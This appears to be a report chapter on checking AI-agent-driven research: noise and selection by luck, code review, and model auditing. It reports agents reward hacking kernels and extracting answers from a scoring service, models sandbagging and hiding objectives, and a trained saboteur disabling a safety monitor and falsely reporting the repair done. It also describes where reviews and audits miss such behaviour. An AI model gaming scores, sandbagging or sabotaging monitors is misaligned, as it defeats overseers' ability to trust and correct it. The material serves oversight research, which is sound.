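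The research agent could not see the private scores, but the agent that rewrote it saw those of all earlier versions. Over 99 attempts, the rewrites could become fitted to the private tasks too, so Srikanth and colleagues ran the final version on four outside benchmarks not used in the selection. It equalled or beat a research agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. On programming-contest problems, for example, it scored 1,790 points, against 1,511 for the engineers' agent and 1,536 for the version the loop started from.

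The researchers also measured reward hacking, on a kind of task that the loop had never used. The agent had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does one calculation on a graphics processor, and it saw how fast the kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then used the kernel in training a real model. They counted it as a hack if it had seemed more than 2% faster in isolation but then crashed or lost over half of that speedup in real training. The agent's starting version did this in 55% of 38 cases and its final version in 32%. The engineers' agent did it in 39%.

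The fall in reward hacking is encouraging because nobody had told the loop to reduce it. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites caused the fall, though the final version's instructions include a reminder that a private test will decide the score, which may have helped. The count also doesn't show how each kernel came to fail, and some of these cases may be honest attempts that didn't work in a larger program. Even so, about a third of the kernels still did much better on the visible test than in use. The hidden test protected the choice between versions of the agent, but it could not stop the chosen version from fitting its work to the next visible score it received.

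### The rule for keeping a change, and selection by luck

The simplest rule is to keep any change that scores better than the current version. This rule takes little effort to apply and misses few real improvements, but with enough attempts it will also let through changes that do nothing.

Suppose an agent tries 700 changes and none of them has any effect. The true score of the program is 70 points before and after every change, but each trial varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, which means that about two-thirds of the scores fall between 69.9 and 70.1. A few fall further out, and the more scores there are, the further out the highest one is likely to be. If the noise follows the usual bell curve, the expected results are these:

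| Useless changes tried | Best score, in standard deviations above the start | False gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.15 points |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.25 points |
| 700 | 3.1 | 0.31 points |

The best of the 700 useless changes appears to gain about 0.31 points. That is 3.1 standard deviations above the start, roughly what to expect from the best of 700. On its own, the result would look convincing, because a single useless change has about one chance in a thousand of reaching it. If the loop scores the start once and then keeps each change that beats the best score so far, it will keep about six of the 700.

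To remove the false gain, the engineer runs the winning version four more times with new random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the data. The luck that made this version the winner does not carry over to the new runs, so they average about 70.00, with a standard error of 0.05. A real gain of 0.31 would remain. The engineer must leave the original score out of the average, because averaging all five scores would keep about 0.06 points of the false gain.

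The same problem returns on a smaller scale if the engineer reruns the top 20 changes four times each and picks the one with the best average. That change will look about 0.09 points better than it is, so it needs another set of runs before anyone reports a result.

Selection by luck appeared in autoresearch almost immediately. In a Hacker News discussion started by simonpure, a reader pointed out that the last "kept improvement" in the project's chart was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. The agent had in effect repeated the experiment with different randomness and kept the better result.

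The changes that Karpathy later moved to the larger model had better support. Five runs of the new version scored 0.2690 on average, against 0.2571 for seven runs of the old one. If both versions vary about equally, that difference is almost four times its standard error. The new version also used less training, and the time needed to beat GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, the 11% reduction that Kahn reports. But the five runs tested all 20 changes together, so some of them may contribute nothing.

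An agent can do much of this checking if instructed to. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes a loop of five-minute training runs in which the agent reran earlier versions to see how much the score varied by chance. It found a noise level of 0.0003 to 0.0005 bits per byte, and once its improvements became that small, it began repeating experiments before trusting them. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) makes such checks a fixed procedure after the search. It measures the noise on each problem, reruns the best version on new random seeds, requires it to win by a set margin, and then removes individual edits to see which ones matter.

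A margin can also go into the loop itself, so that a change has to beat the current version by more than the usual noise. *TAME* (2026) tested this with a language model that repeatedly revised another model's instructions. Without a margin, 54 of the 120 accepted revisions brought no gain on a separate test, and in 7 of 10 runs the loop at some point adopted instructions that made the test result clearly worse. A margin of one standard error prevented every such drop. The loop accepted a third as many revisions and gained 0.034, against 0.037 without the margin, a difference too small to measure reliably. A margin of two standard errors was too strict, as the gain fell to 0.013 and two of the ten runs accepted no revisions.

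*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports a less favourable result for strict rules. When loops used a test of only 16 examples and kept every apparent improvement, their scores on that test rose by an average of 12.5 points, or two more correct answers. On held-out examples, they finished 0.6 points below their starting score, which is indistinguishable from no change. Stricter acceptance rules did not fix this, and loops using one such rule finished about two points lower still, though that difference could be due to chance.

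The two results are compatible. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, its score on 16 questions has a standard error of about 11 points. No rule can reliably detect a true improvement of two points from such a test, and a strict rule will reject good changes along with bad ones. On 1,600 questions, the standard error is about one point. The engineer should therefore enlarge the test before refining the rule. The Darwin Gödel Machine limited the amount of testing by trying every new version on 10 tasks, those that passed on 50 more, and only the most promising on 200.

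AIDE² accepted any rewrite with a higher grade, however small the difference. Its seven accepted rewrites gained about 0.011 each on average, while Srikanth and colleagues regard differences of up to 0.007 as well within the noise, so one or two of the seven may have been luck. The total gain of 0.075 is much harder to explain by luck, and the outside benchmarks support it. The researchers admit that the final agent is hard to interpret and that they don't know which of its parts help. Wrongly accepting a change does more harm in a loop like this than in a single experiment, because every later rewrite builds on it.

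More repetition would settle many of these doubts, but it soon becomes expensive. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an agent improved by the loop was also better at running the loop. They ran it three times with that agent and three times with the engineers' agent, and the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The runs varied too much for the comparison to be conclusive, and the team judged that doing enough runs for a firm answer would cost too much.

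Repeating runs and requiring a minimum margin of improvement protect only against chance results. They don't rule out a training program that is faster because it skips every fifth batch, since it will be faster on every seed and by a wide margin.

### A carefully built objective: Anthropic's April project

Wen and colleagues put considerable effort into preventing reward hacking, so their project is a good test of how well careful design can prevent it. They studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as a proxy for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

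Written out, the score is:

recovered gap = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct answers − weak teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 64.6% recovers 23% of the gap, and one that brings it to 79.4% recovers 97%. The two researchers recovered 23% by tuning four methods from earlier work, and the nine agents recovered 97%. In both cases, the model's task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer.

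Wen and colleagues chose the problem, the scoring rule, the two models and the data, and they set aside test examples from both familiar and unfamiliar sources. They also removed patterns that might reveal the answers. In the programming task, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at each level of difficulty so that a model could not guess whether a solution was correct from difficulty alone.

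The agents found other ways to raise their scores. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In programming, they ran the solutions to see which ones worked, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. Some agents trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next. Others extracted answers from the scoring service by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had not predicted any of this. When the researchers blocked one trick, the agents found another. Tricks could also spread between agents, because they shared findings and code.

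Limiting how often the agents could ask for a score suppressed the cheating only when the limit was very tight, about ten requests over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents planned their requests more carefully. Coarser scores might help in principle, because a score rounded to the nearest percent rarely shows the effect of changing one answer among thousands.

Data from unfamiliar sources did not expose the shortcuts in mathematics and programming either. The most common answer tends to be right in a new set of competition problems too, so a method that relies on this passes the held-out test. Passing shows that a method works beyond the examples the agent used to develop it, but not that it works for the intended reason if the same shortcut also works on the held-out data. The researchers therefore had the agents compete only on the chat task, which was harder to cheat on,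 and saved mathematics and programming for checking whether the resulting ideas carried over.

The 97% should be discounted somewhat for the same reason. The agents could request scores on the test set as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues concede that this in effect made it a validation set, which developers use for tuning. Some of the 97% may come from luck and from fitting the test. Still, the agents had found something real, since their best method also worked in mathematics and programming with only some tuning of its settings. A second idea worked in mathematics but failed in programming, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor there.

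The researchers then tried one of the better ideas, though not the best, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew out the larger model's own judgement badly, because they tried only one simple way of asking for it. One failed attempt with one idea is weak evidence that such methods can't work at full size, but nobody has yet shown that they do. The contest used models with about half a billion and four billion parameters, far smaller than commercial ones.

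In August, Anthropic (2026) published a follow-up with a broader objective. Agents had to reduce failures such as deception, as measured by public safety benchmarks, without making the model less capable. On average, the agents' best ideas did better than ideas from experienced researchers. The best method against deception also passed a separate audit, in which another AI system questions the model over many turns, and it worked on a model 4.5 times as large, though that model had only nine billion parameters. The April team had recommended these checks on new tests and model sizes.

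Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of safety research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work on for a long time without overfitting. At the time, understanding and checking the agents' ideas took them far less effort than coming up with those ideas themselves would have. They expect that to change if agents optimise for results alone, because some of the ideas would then be hard for people to verify.

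## Reviewing the changes a system proposes

Repeat runs could not expose the change that skipped every fifth batch, but reading the code would have. Careful reading has hardly become any faster, though, so unchecked changes pile up.

### Why checking comes to fill the working day

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain when only part of a job becomes faster:

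speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/k)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. If the whole job used to take 1 unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − f and the faster part now takes f/k. The speedup is the old total time divided by the new total time.

Suppose an engineer finishes ten changes in a 40-hour week, spending 32 hours producing them and 8 hours checking them. If agents make production 8 times faster, ten changes take 4 hours to produce but still take 8 hours to check. The whole job takes 12 hours, which is 3.3 times faster, and checking rises from 20% of her time to 67%. If she keeps working 40 hours a week, she finishes 33 changes and spends almost 27 hours checking them.

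As in Kwa's example, faster production can only help so much. Even instant production would increase her output by at most a factor of 5. She would get the same increase by keeping her current agents and halving the time each check takes. If she instead limited checking to the old 8 hours, the other 32 hours would yield 80 changes, and each would get 6 minutes of her attention instead of 48.

The law assumes that a change needs as much checking as before, which may be optimistic. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

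Anthropic uses Amdahl's law to explain its bottleneck in human review. Meta has published figures on the same problem. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the size of a typical change there doubled in a year and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of agents, while the share of changes reviewed by someone within 24 hours fell. Some companies have responded by taking people out of the process. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a mid-sized company where managers ordered staff to double their output with AI, after which AI review largely replaced human review.

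### Sorting changes by possible harm

A less drastic response is to focus human review on the changes where a mistake would do the most damage. Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes a week and needs half an hour to read each one carefully. Reading them all would take 500 hours a week, or more than twelve people working full time. If the team can spare 65 hours, it can read 130 changes. An automated reviewer might read all 1,000, while people read the 100 riskiest and a random 30 of the other 900.

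Meta's system for this, RADAR, handles changes written by agents in several steps. It first excludes certain code, such as code that falls under financial-reporting law. It also checks the runbook, the standard instructions the agent worked from. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days and engineers seldom had to undo them. A statistical model then predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident. Only the safest 20% of changes proceed, or the safest 50% for runbooks with a strong record. Finally, a language model reads the code and must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

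A change that fails any step goes to a person. If it passes every step, it waits for a set period during which a person can still reject it. Daily limits keep any one runbook from making too many changes to the codebase.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes, including some that people wrote, and about 331,000 of them have gone into the codebase. Engineers undid RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one-fiftieth as high. Adams and colleagues do not claim that RADAR's review caused these differences. RADAR selects changes for low risk, so they would probably have caused less trouble whoever reviewed them. The figures are good evidence that RADAR can identify low-risk changes, but weak evidence about how many faults the language model would catch in a risky change.

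The sorting also misses some changes that cause incidents. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The team above receives 10,000 changes over ten weeks. If ten of them would cause an incident, the model would flag 1,000 changes, including six of those ten. A flagged change would be about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. The other four harmful changes would be among the 9,000 that people mostly never see.

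Meta's risk model is also harder to apply to AI research because it learns mainly from production incidents. A few lines of code can make a training program skip a fifth of its data. This causes no outage, but it produces a slightly worse model, and nobody may ever trace the problem to the change. A company that sorts AI research code therefore has to consider what a change affects as well as how likely it is to break something. A person should review any edit to the evaluator, the training data, the agents' permissions or the monitoring software, however small. Meta has a rule of this kind. It excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names from automatic approval, so that agents don't alter the testing system without human oversight.

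### What automated reviewers catch

At Anthropic, a Claude model reads every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can enter the codebase. In a retrospective test, the company found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. That would have been a real gain, because engineers and the existing checks had missed all of those bugs. But the test covered only bugs that had caused a visible incident, so it excluded any that quietly distorted an experiment. Anthropic also did not say how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

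Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a larger test from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. They traced each bug to the change that introduced it and gave that change to review agents without telling them it contained a bug. On 1,000 changes from open-source projects, the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model tested from five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time.

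People caught 50% of the bugs in this test, but only because the researchers drew half of the bugs from human review comments and half from bugs that surfaced later. The best agent found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, about twice the share in Anthropic's test. However, the two tests used different code and models, and the agent may have been trained on the open-source code. Agents did up to 25.5% worse on 800 changes from a large company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the project beyond the changed lines.

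The strongest models opened the file with the bug in almost 96% of runs but identified the bug in only 56%, so they had much more trouble understanding what was wrong than finding where to look. The agents also spent only about 8% of their steps running the code. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the condition was meant to do. When one agent writes the code, the comment and the description, the same mistake can easily appear in all three, or the comment and description can hide a mistake in the code.

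Shen and colleagues tested models on the stricter task of accepting or rejecting a change, using 90 agent-written changes to Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 passed the ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and the researchers' own checks. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted 45% of the wrong changes, and no other model or setting did better. Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable, because the original requests for 32 of the 55 changes may not have required what the stronger tests checked.

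The researchers found that about 167 of every 1,000 Django changes that pass the ordinary tests fail the stronger ones. An AI reviewer that accepts 45% of these faulty changes would let 75 through. Across all models and settings, the AI reviewers also rejected about 9% of correct changes, which would be 71 of the other 833. The faulty share of accepted changes would fall from 17% to 9%, but more than two in five rejections would be mistakes. At about nine cents per Opus review, this is a useful filter, but it cannot replace human reviewers.

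False alarm rates vary even more across models than miss rates do. In an experiment reported in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct hardware designs, while eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) said that people who get too many false alarms start to ignore the feedback and miss the real problems.

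The results are this uneven partly because some faults contradict the surrounding code, while others violate only an unwritten requirement. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which tested only a handful of functions, Claude found every textbook bug, such as a loop that stops one step early, in every run. Other functions broke a convention of their field, such as the way insurers divide a premium over part of a year. Models found those faults between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the convention and the model. The training program has the same problem, since nothing in its code specifies that the model must see all the data. If the engineer writes that requirement down, a reviewer can check the change against it.

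There is less evidence on how well people find faults in AI-written code. In Yang and colleagues' data, human reviewers were better than agents at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at spotting severe bugs. The paper also cites a controlled experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which showing reviewers AI-suggested corrections lengthened review by 5.5%, because they felt obliged to check the suggestions too. The delay disappeared when Meta collapsed the suggestions on the reviewer's screen. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists reviewers' fatigue and their tendency to over-trust automation among the questions for future studies.

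Yang and colleagues conclude that review without people is defensible only for narrow, low-stakes changes. Given the rapid improvement they measured, this boundary will probably move, and they advise each company to set it by testing review agents on its own code.

### When author and reviewer are the same model

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer reads every internal change, and that the same Codex model writes and reviews the code. At Anthropic, Claude reviews code that Claude mostly wrote. When a model reviews its own code, a misunderstanding that led it to write a fault may also lead it to approve the fault.

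Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers miss the same thing. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of faulty items that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The researchers had 15 openly available models judge the same statements and read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. One method of reading them gave an average correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. The table applies these values to a first checker that misses 10% of faults.

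| Second checker | Its own miss rate | Correlation | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 5% | 0 | 0.5% |
| Different family | 5% | 0.26 | 2.2% |
| Same family | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| Same family, more accurate | 2.5% | 0.36 | 1.9% |
| Misses only what the first also misses | 5% | 0.69 | 5% |

Anyone who treats two approvals as independent would expect 50 missed faults in 10,000, but the real number might be 220 or 290. Using a reviewer from another model family helps a little, but in this example a more accurate reviewer from the same family helps more. Gorbett and colleagues also found only a small difference between same-family and mixed-family pairs. With the same method, both models accepted 9.8% of false statements when they came from one family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method, same-family pairs accepted slightly fewer.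 They caution that errors may be more closely correlated when one model judges another's work than when both judge fixed statements.

Experiments on code also suggest that the reviewer's ability matters at least as much as its model family. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer could rewrite a solution but not run it.

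| Author | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5's solutions improved considerably when it reviewed its own work, and improved more when Claude, the stronger model, reviewed it. Claude's solutions didn't improve when it reviewed its own work, and they got worse when GPT-5.5 reviewed it. A rule requiring a reviewer from another company would therefore have made Claude's solutions worse.

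Some evidence suggests that using different models as reviewers helps. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a more capable reviewer. In a study by Yang and colleagues, a panel of three different models caught slightly fewer bugs than three runs of one model. Any advantage from mixing may also shrink as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes when they are more accurate or come from the same developer.

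A model reviewing its own work should at least start in a fresh session, which is an easy way to reduce its bias in favor of that work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the correctness of their own code, either in the conversation where they wrote it or in a new one. In a new conversation, the models rated a working solution above a failing one 99% of the time. In the original conversation, they did so only 89% to 92% of the time, mainly because they rated their faulty code too highly. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code did not produce this effect.

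The case for same-family review is mainly practical. A company's own model may be the best reviewer it has, and using it avoids sending confidential research code to a competitor. However, the reviewer will not flag errors it shares with the model that wrote the change. These experiments concern unintentional mistakes, but Khullar and colleagues also mention an older worry that a model acting against its developers might approve sabotage by another copy of itself.

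A review by a model from the same family as the one that proposed the change is a useful filter, but a company should not count it as an independent approval. For the riskiest changes, the company can add a human reviewer and a different kind of check, such as the batch counter, whose result does not depend on either model's assessment of the code.

### Sampling the rest

Each week, the team in the earlier example also reads 30 randomly chosen changes from the 900 it considers less risky. If a share p of those changes is faulty, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one faulty change is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 1% are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one faulty change, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The team would reach 300 after ten weeks.

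| Share of changes that are faulty | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3% | 26% |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every fault in the sample. If they notice only half, they have a 78% chance of finding at least one fault in a sample of 300, and they need a sample of about 600 to reach the same 95%.

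Sampling works for common faults because a few examples reveal a pattern that the team can then correct everywhere. It does little against rare, severe faults. Suppose one of the 9,000 less risky changes from those ten weeks disables a safety test. The team reads 300 of the 9,000, so it has about a 3% chance of reading that change. It would have to read 8,550 to have a 95% chance. Finding no faults in the sample would still be compatible with a fault rate of up to about 1%, or 90 faulty changes in 9,000. To guard against rare, severe faults, the team has to rely on the sorting, on barriers that keep agents away from critical code, and on tests of the finished model.

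The random sample, however, does test the sorting itself. If people find 6 faulty changes in a sample of 300 that the automated reviewer approved, about 2% of the less risky changes are faulty, or between 1% and 4% allowing for chance. The team can then decide whether to send more changes to people. The sample has to be chosen at random and hidden from the agents, because agents that could predict which changes people will review might learn to behave differently on those changes.

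### Recording who approved what

To learn from these results, a company has to know how each change was accepted. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track random subsets of AI-generated work, including code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of training runs. For each item, the company would record the kind of human review it received, how much AI helped with that review, which defects were found, when, and how serious they were. They also suggest measuring how much time researchers spend on review.

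The kind of review matters because "approved by a person" can mean that someone spent an hour reading the change or just clicked a button after the automated reviewer found nothing. In the engineer's week, the signature would look the same whether the engineer spent 48 minutes or 6 minutes on each change.

Fault records are also easy to misread. A company that sends its riskiest changes to people may later find more faults in those changes than in the others, even if the reviewers did excellent work. For a fair comparison, the company can assign some changes at random to full human review or to automated review alone, so that the two groups have similar risk, and then count the faults that surface later.

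Meta already uses such records to set how much freedom an agent gets. If engineers have repeatedly had to undo changes from one runbook, RADAR sends that runbook's changes to people, even if it lets identical changes from another runbook through.

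## Auditing and stress-testing results and new models

Several changes can each pass review and still not produce the total improvement that the agents report. The changes may interfere with one another, or the trials that tested them may have been too short. An auditor therefore starts from the finished result, works out what evidence there would be if the claim were false, and looks for that evidence.

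### Auditing a research result

Suppose the agents that tuned the training program report that data loading no longer holds up the processors, that a full training run takes 76.5 hours instead of 100, and that the model is as accurate as before.

The auditor first traces every number to the run that produced it, along with the code, settings and data for that run. The figure of 76.5 hours fails this check because no such run exists. The agents calculated it from trials that lasted an hour or less. It may turn out to be right, but the report presents an estimate as a measurement.

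Tracing also means comparing the agents' account of their work with the code. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes some solutions by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that automated graders had marked as cheating. The model had stated numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did. peralice had only skimmed what the model wrote about the solutions, and at first took the flags for errors in the graders. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda, calls for ways of storing results that stop agents from altering them, or at least record every alteration.

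The next job is to rerun the work from scratch on a clean machine, with the original data, the recorded code and new random seeds. Rerunning it in the agents' own folder isn't enough, because the result may depend on a file left over from an earlier attempt. An agent can do the rerun, preferably in a fresh session and without knowing what number to expect.

The time this check takes is harder to avoid. Training the full model once with the old program and once with the new one takes 176.5 hours. Each later run saves 23.5 hours, so the company recovers that time only after eight runs. To save time, the company could use the new program for the next model it would train anyway, and compare the training time with the log of the last one. But if the two models differ in other ways, the auditor can't tell how much of the saving came from the agents' changes.

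A report can also mislead by leaving out runs. Suppose the agents report five runs with an average saving of 10%, but the logs contain seven more, averaging 1%, that the agents excluded as faulty. The average saving over all twelve runs is just under 5%. Excluding the seven may be right, for instance if a machine failed. The auditor needs to know why the agents excluded each run, and whether they decided to do so before or after they saw its result.

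*Human-Guided Agentic Research* lists further questions for auditors of exploratory work, where agents choose their own path: which decisions shaped the outcome, which directions the agents dropped or never tried and why, and whether they kept to the goal they were given. One unnoticed early error can invalidate every experiment that builds on it, so an auditor with little time should check the early decisions that most of the work depends on before the final write-up.

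The last step is to test the result at another scale. In the one-hour trial, the processors spent 15% of the time waiting for data. A full-size run may spend more time on communication between thousands of processors and only 4% waiting for data, in which case faster loading could save at most 4 of the 100 hours. Short runs at one or two intermediate sizes would show whether the saving shrinks as the model grows, using a fraction of the compute of full training.

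### What an auditor needs to check a new model

Claims about a new model are harder to check because they cover situations that nobody has seen yet. "The model is safe" is too vague for any observation to refute, so an auditor has to break it into narrower claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would refute it | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do a certain dangerous task | One success under favourable conditions | Freedom to prompt the model in any way and to train it further |
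| It doesn't sabotage the company's research | Cases of sabotage in realistic work | The company's tools, code and instructions, and records of internal use |
| It has no hidden objective | A pattern of behaviour that its stated training goals don't explain | Its internal activity and training data |
| It behaves no worse than its predecessor | More misconduct on the same tests | Both models and the full set of tests |

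The comparison with a predecessor is the easiest of these to support. In Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, one AI model invents scenarios and tests another model in long conversations, while other models grade the transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) cautions that the scores are meaningful mainly relative to one another, because their level depends on how many of the scenarios invite misconduct. After auditing its Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic reported slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in its predecessor. That finding is fairly credible, since the company had no incentive to exaggerate it.

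Companies support the broader claims with several kinds of evidence. For one new model in June 2026, Anthropic used reports from pilot users, monitoring of internal use, a review of the training data, an automated audit, and Claude's review of the assessment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar mix of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits.

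Auditors need unusually wide access to check a claim that a model can't do something, because the model might be hiding its ability, which evaluators call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) staged a contest to see whether auditors could detect sandbagging, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on certain tests. The other three did not sandbag, but could have odd, harmless habits that might cause false alarms.

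The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. Coin tosses would have averaged 2.5 correct answers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors classified two of the five correctly.

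Training on a single correct example of a test question brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this training anyway, because it removes underperformance even when nobody can prove it was there. With so few models and one team of auditors, the contest can't give a reliable detection rate, but it shows that many hours of expert work may not be enough to detect sandbagging.

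Outside auditors have to negotiate their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes an agreement for the research group's staff to work at OpenAI for six weeks and examine its internal alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this and three similar agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised.

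### The hidden-objective exercise of 2025

Recent audits take much of their design from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025), which tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model had but didn't admit to. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the automatic graders that supply scores during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

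Four teams then investigated the model for worrying behaviour and its causes, without knowing the objective or how the model had acquired it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its answers, as a customer would, and didn't find it.

This suggests that access matters, but four teams are too few to settle the question. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. The same people also can't repeat the exercise, because they now know the answer.

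### What automated auditors have achieved since

AI agents can repeat an audit any number of times, starting each time without knowing the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that an agent with access to a model's internal activity and training data found the model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early guesses. When many agents worked in parallel and another process pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. These rates may be somewhat inflated because the researchers had developed the agent on the same model.

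Two other agents in that project had narrower jobs. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher specified, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The other held hundreds of probing conversations with a model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but people had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) measured how much this human reading contributes in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work without trying to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one of the saboteurs disabled the monitor's detection and reported the repair as done.

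An auditing agent generated about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to judge the five models, and he identified all of them correctly. The agent had flagged the sabotage in almost every transcript where it occurred, but its summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three sabotaging models.

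Averaging the scores hid the evidence. Suppose 20 of 2,100 transcripts contain clear sabotage and score 9 out of 10 for misconduct, while the rest score 2. The average is 2.07, almost the same as a harmless model's. A person who opens the 20 highest-scoring transcripts would see the problem within minutes.

The researchers had made this comparison harder than a real one, because even the harmless versions behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic sells. Against a well-behaved model, the average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs. But the saboteurs did not try to hide, so the result offers little reassurance about a model that does try.

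The largest comparison so far is by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models had also learned not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right.

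| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | Has the model continue many varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | Has the model write what a user might say next, many times over | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | Supplies the first words of the model's answers to many prompts | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | Provides summaries of test conversations from an earlier audit | 30.9% |
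| Honesty steering | Alters the model's internal activity to make it more candid | 22.3% |

The three best tools had a second AI model write the varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. The agent also misread good evidence. One model grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the Petri summaries described this accurately, but the agent attributed it to flattery. Honesty steering did harm because the altered models admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads.

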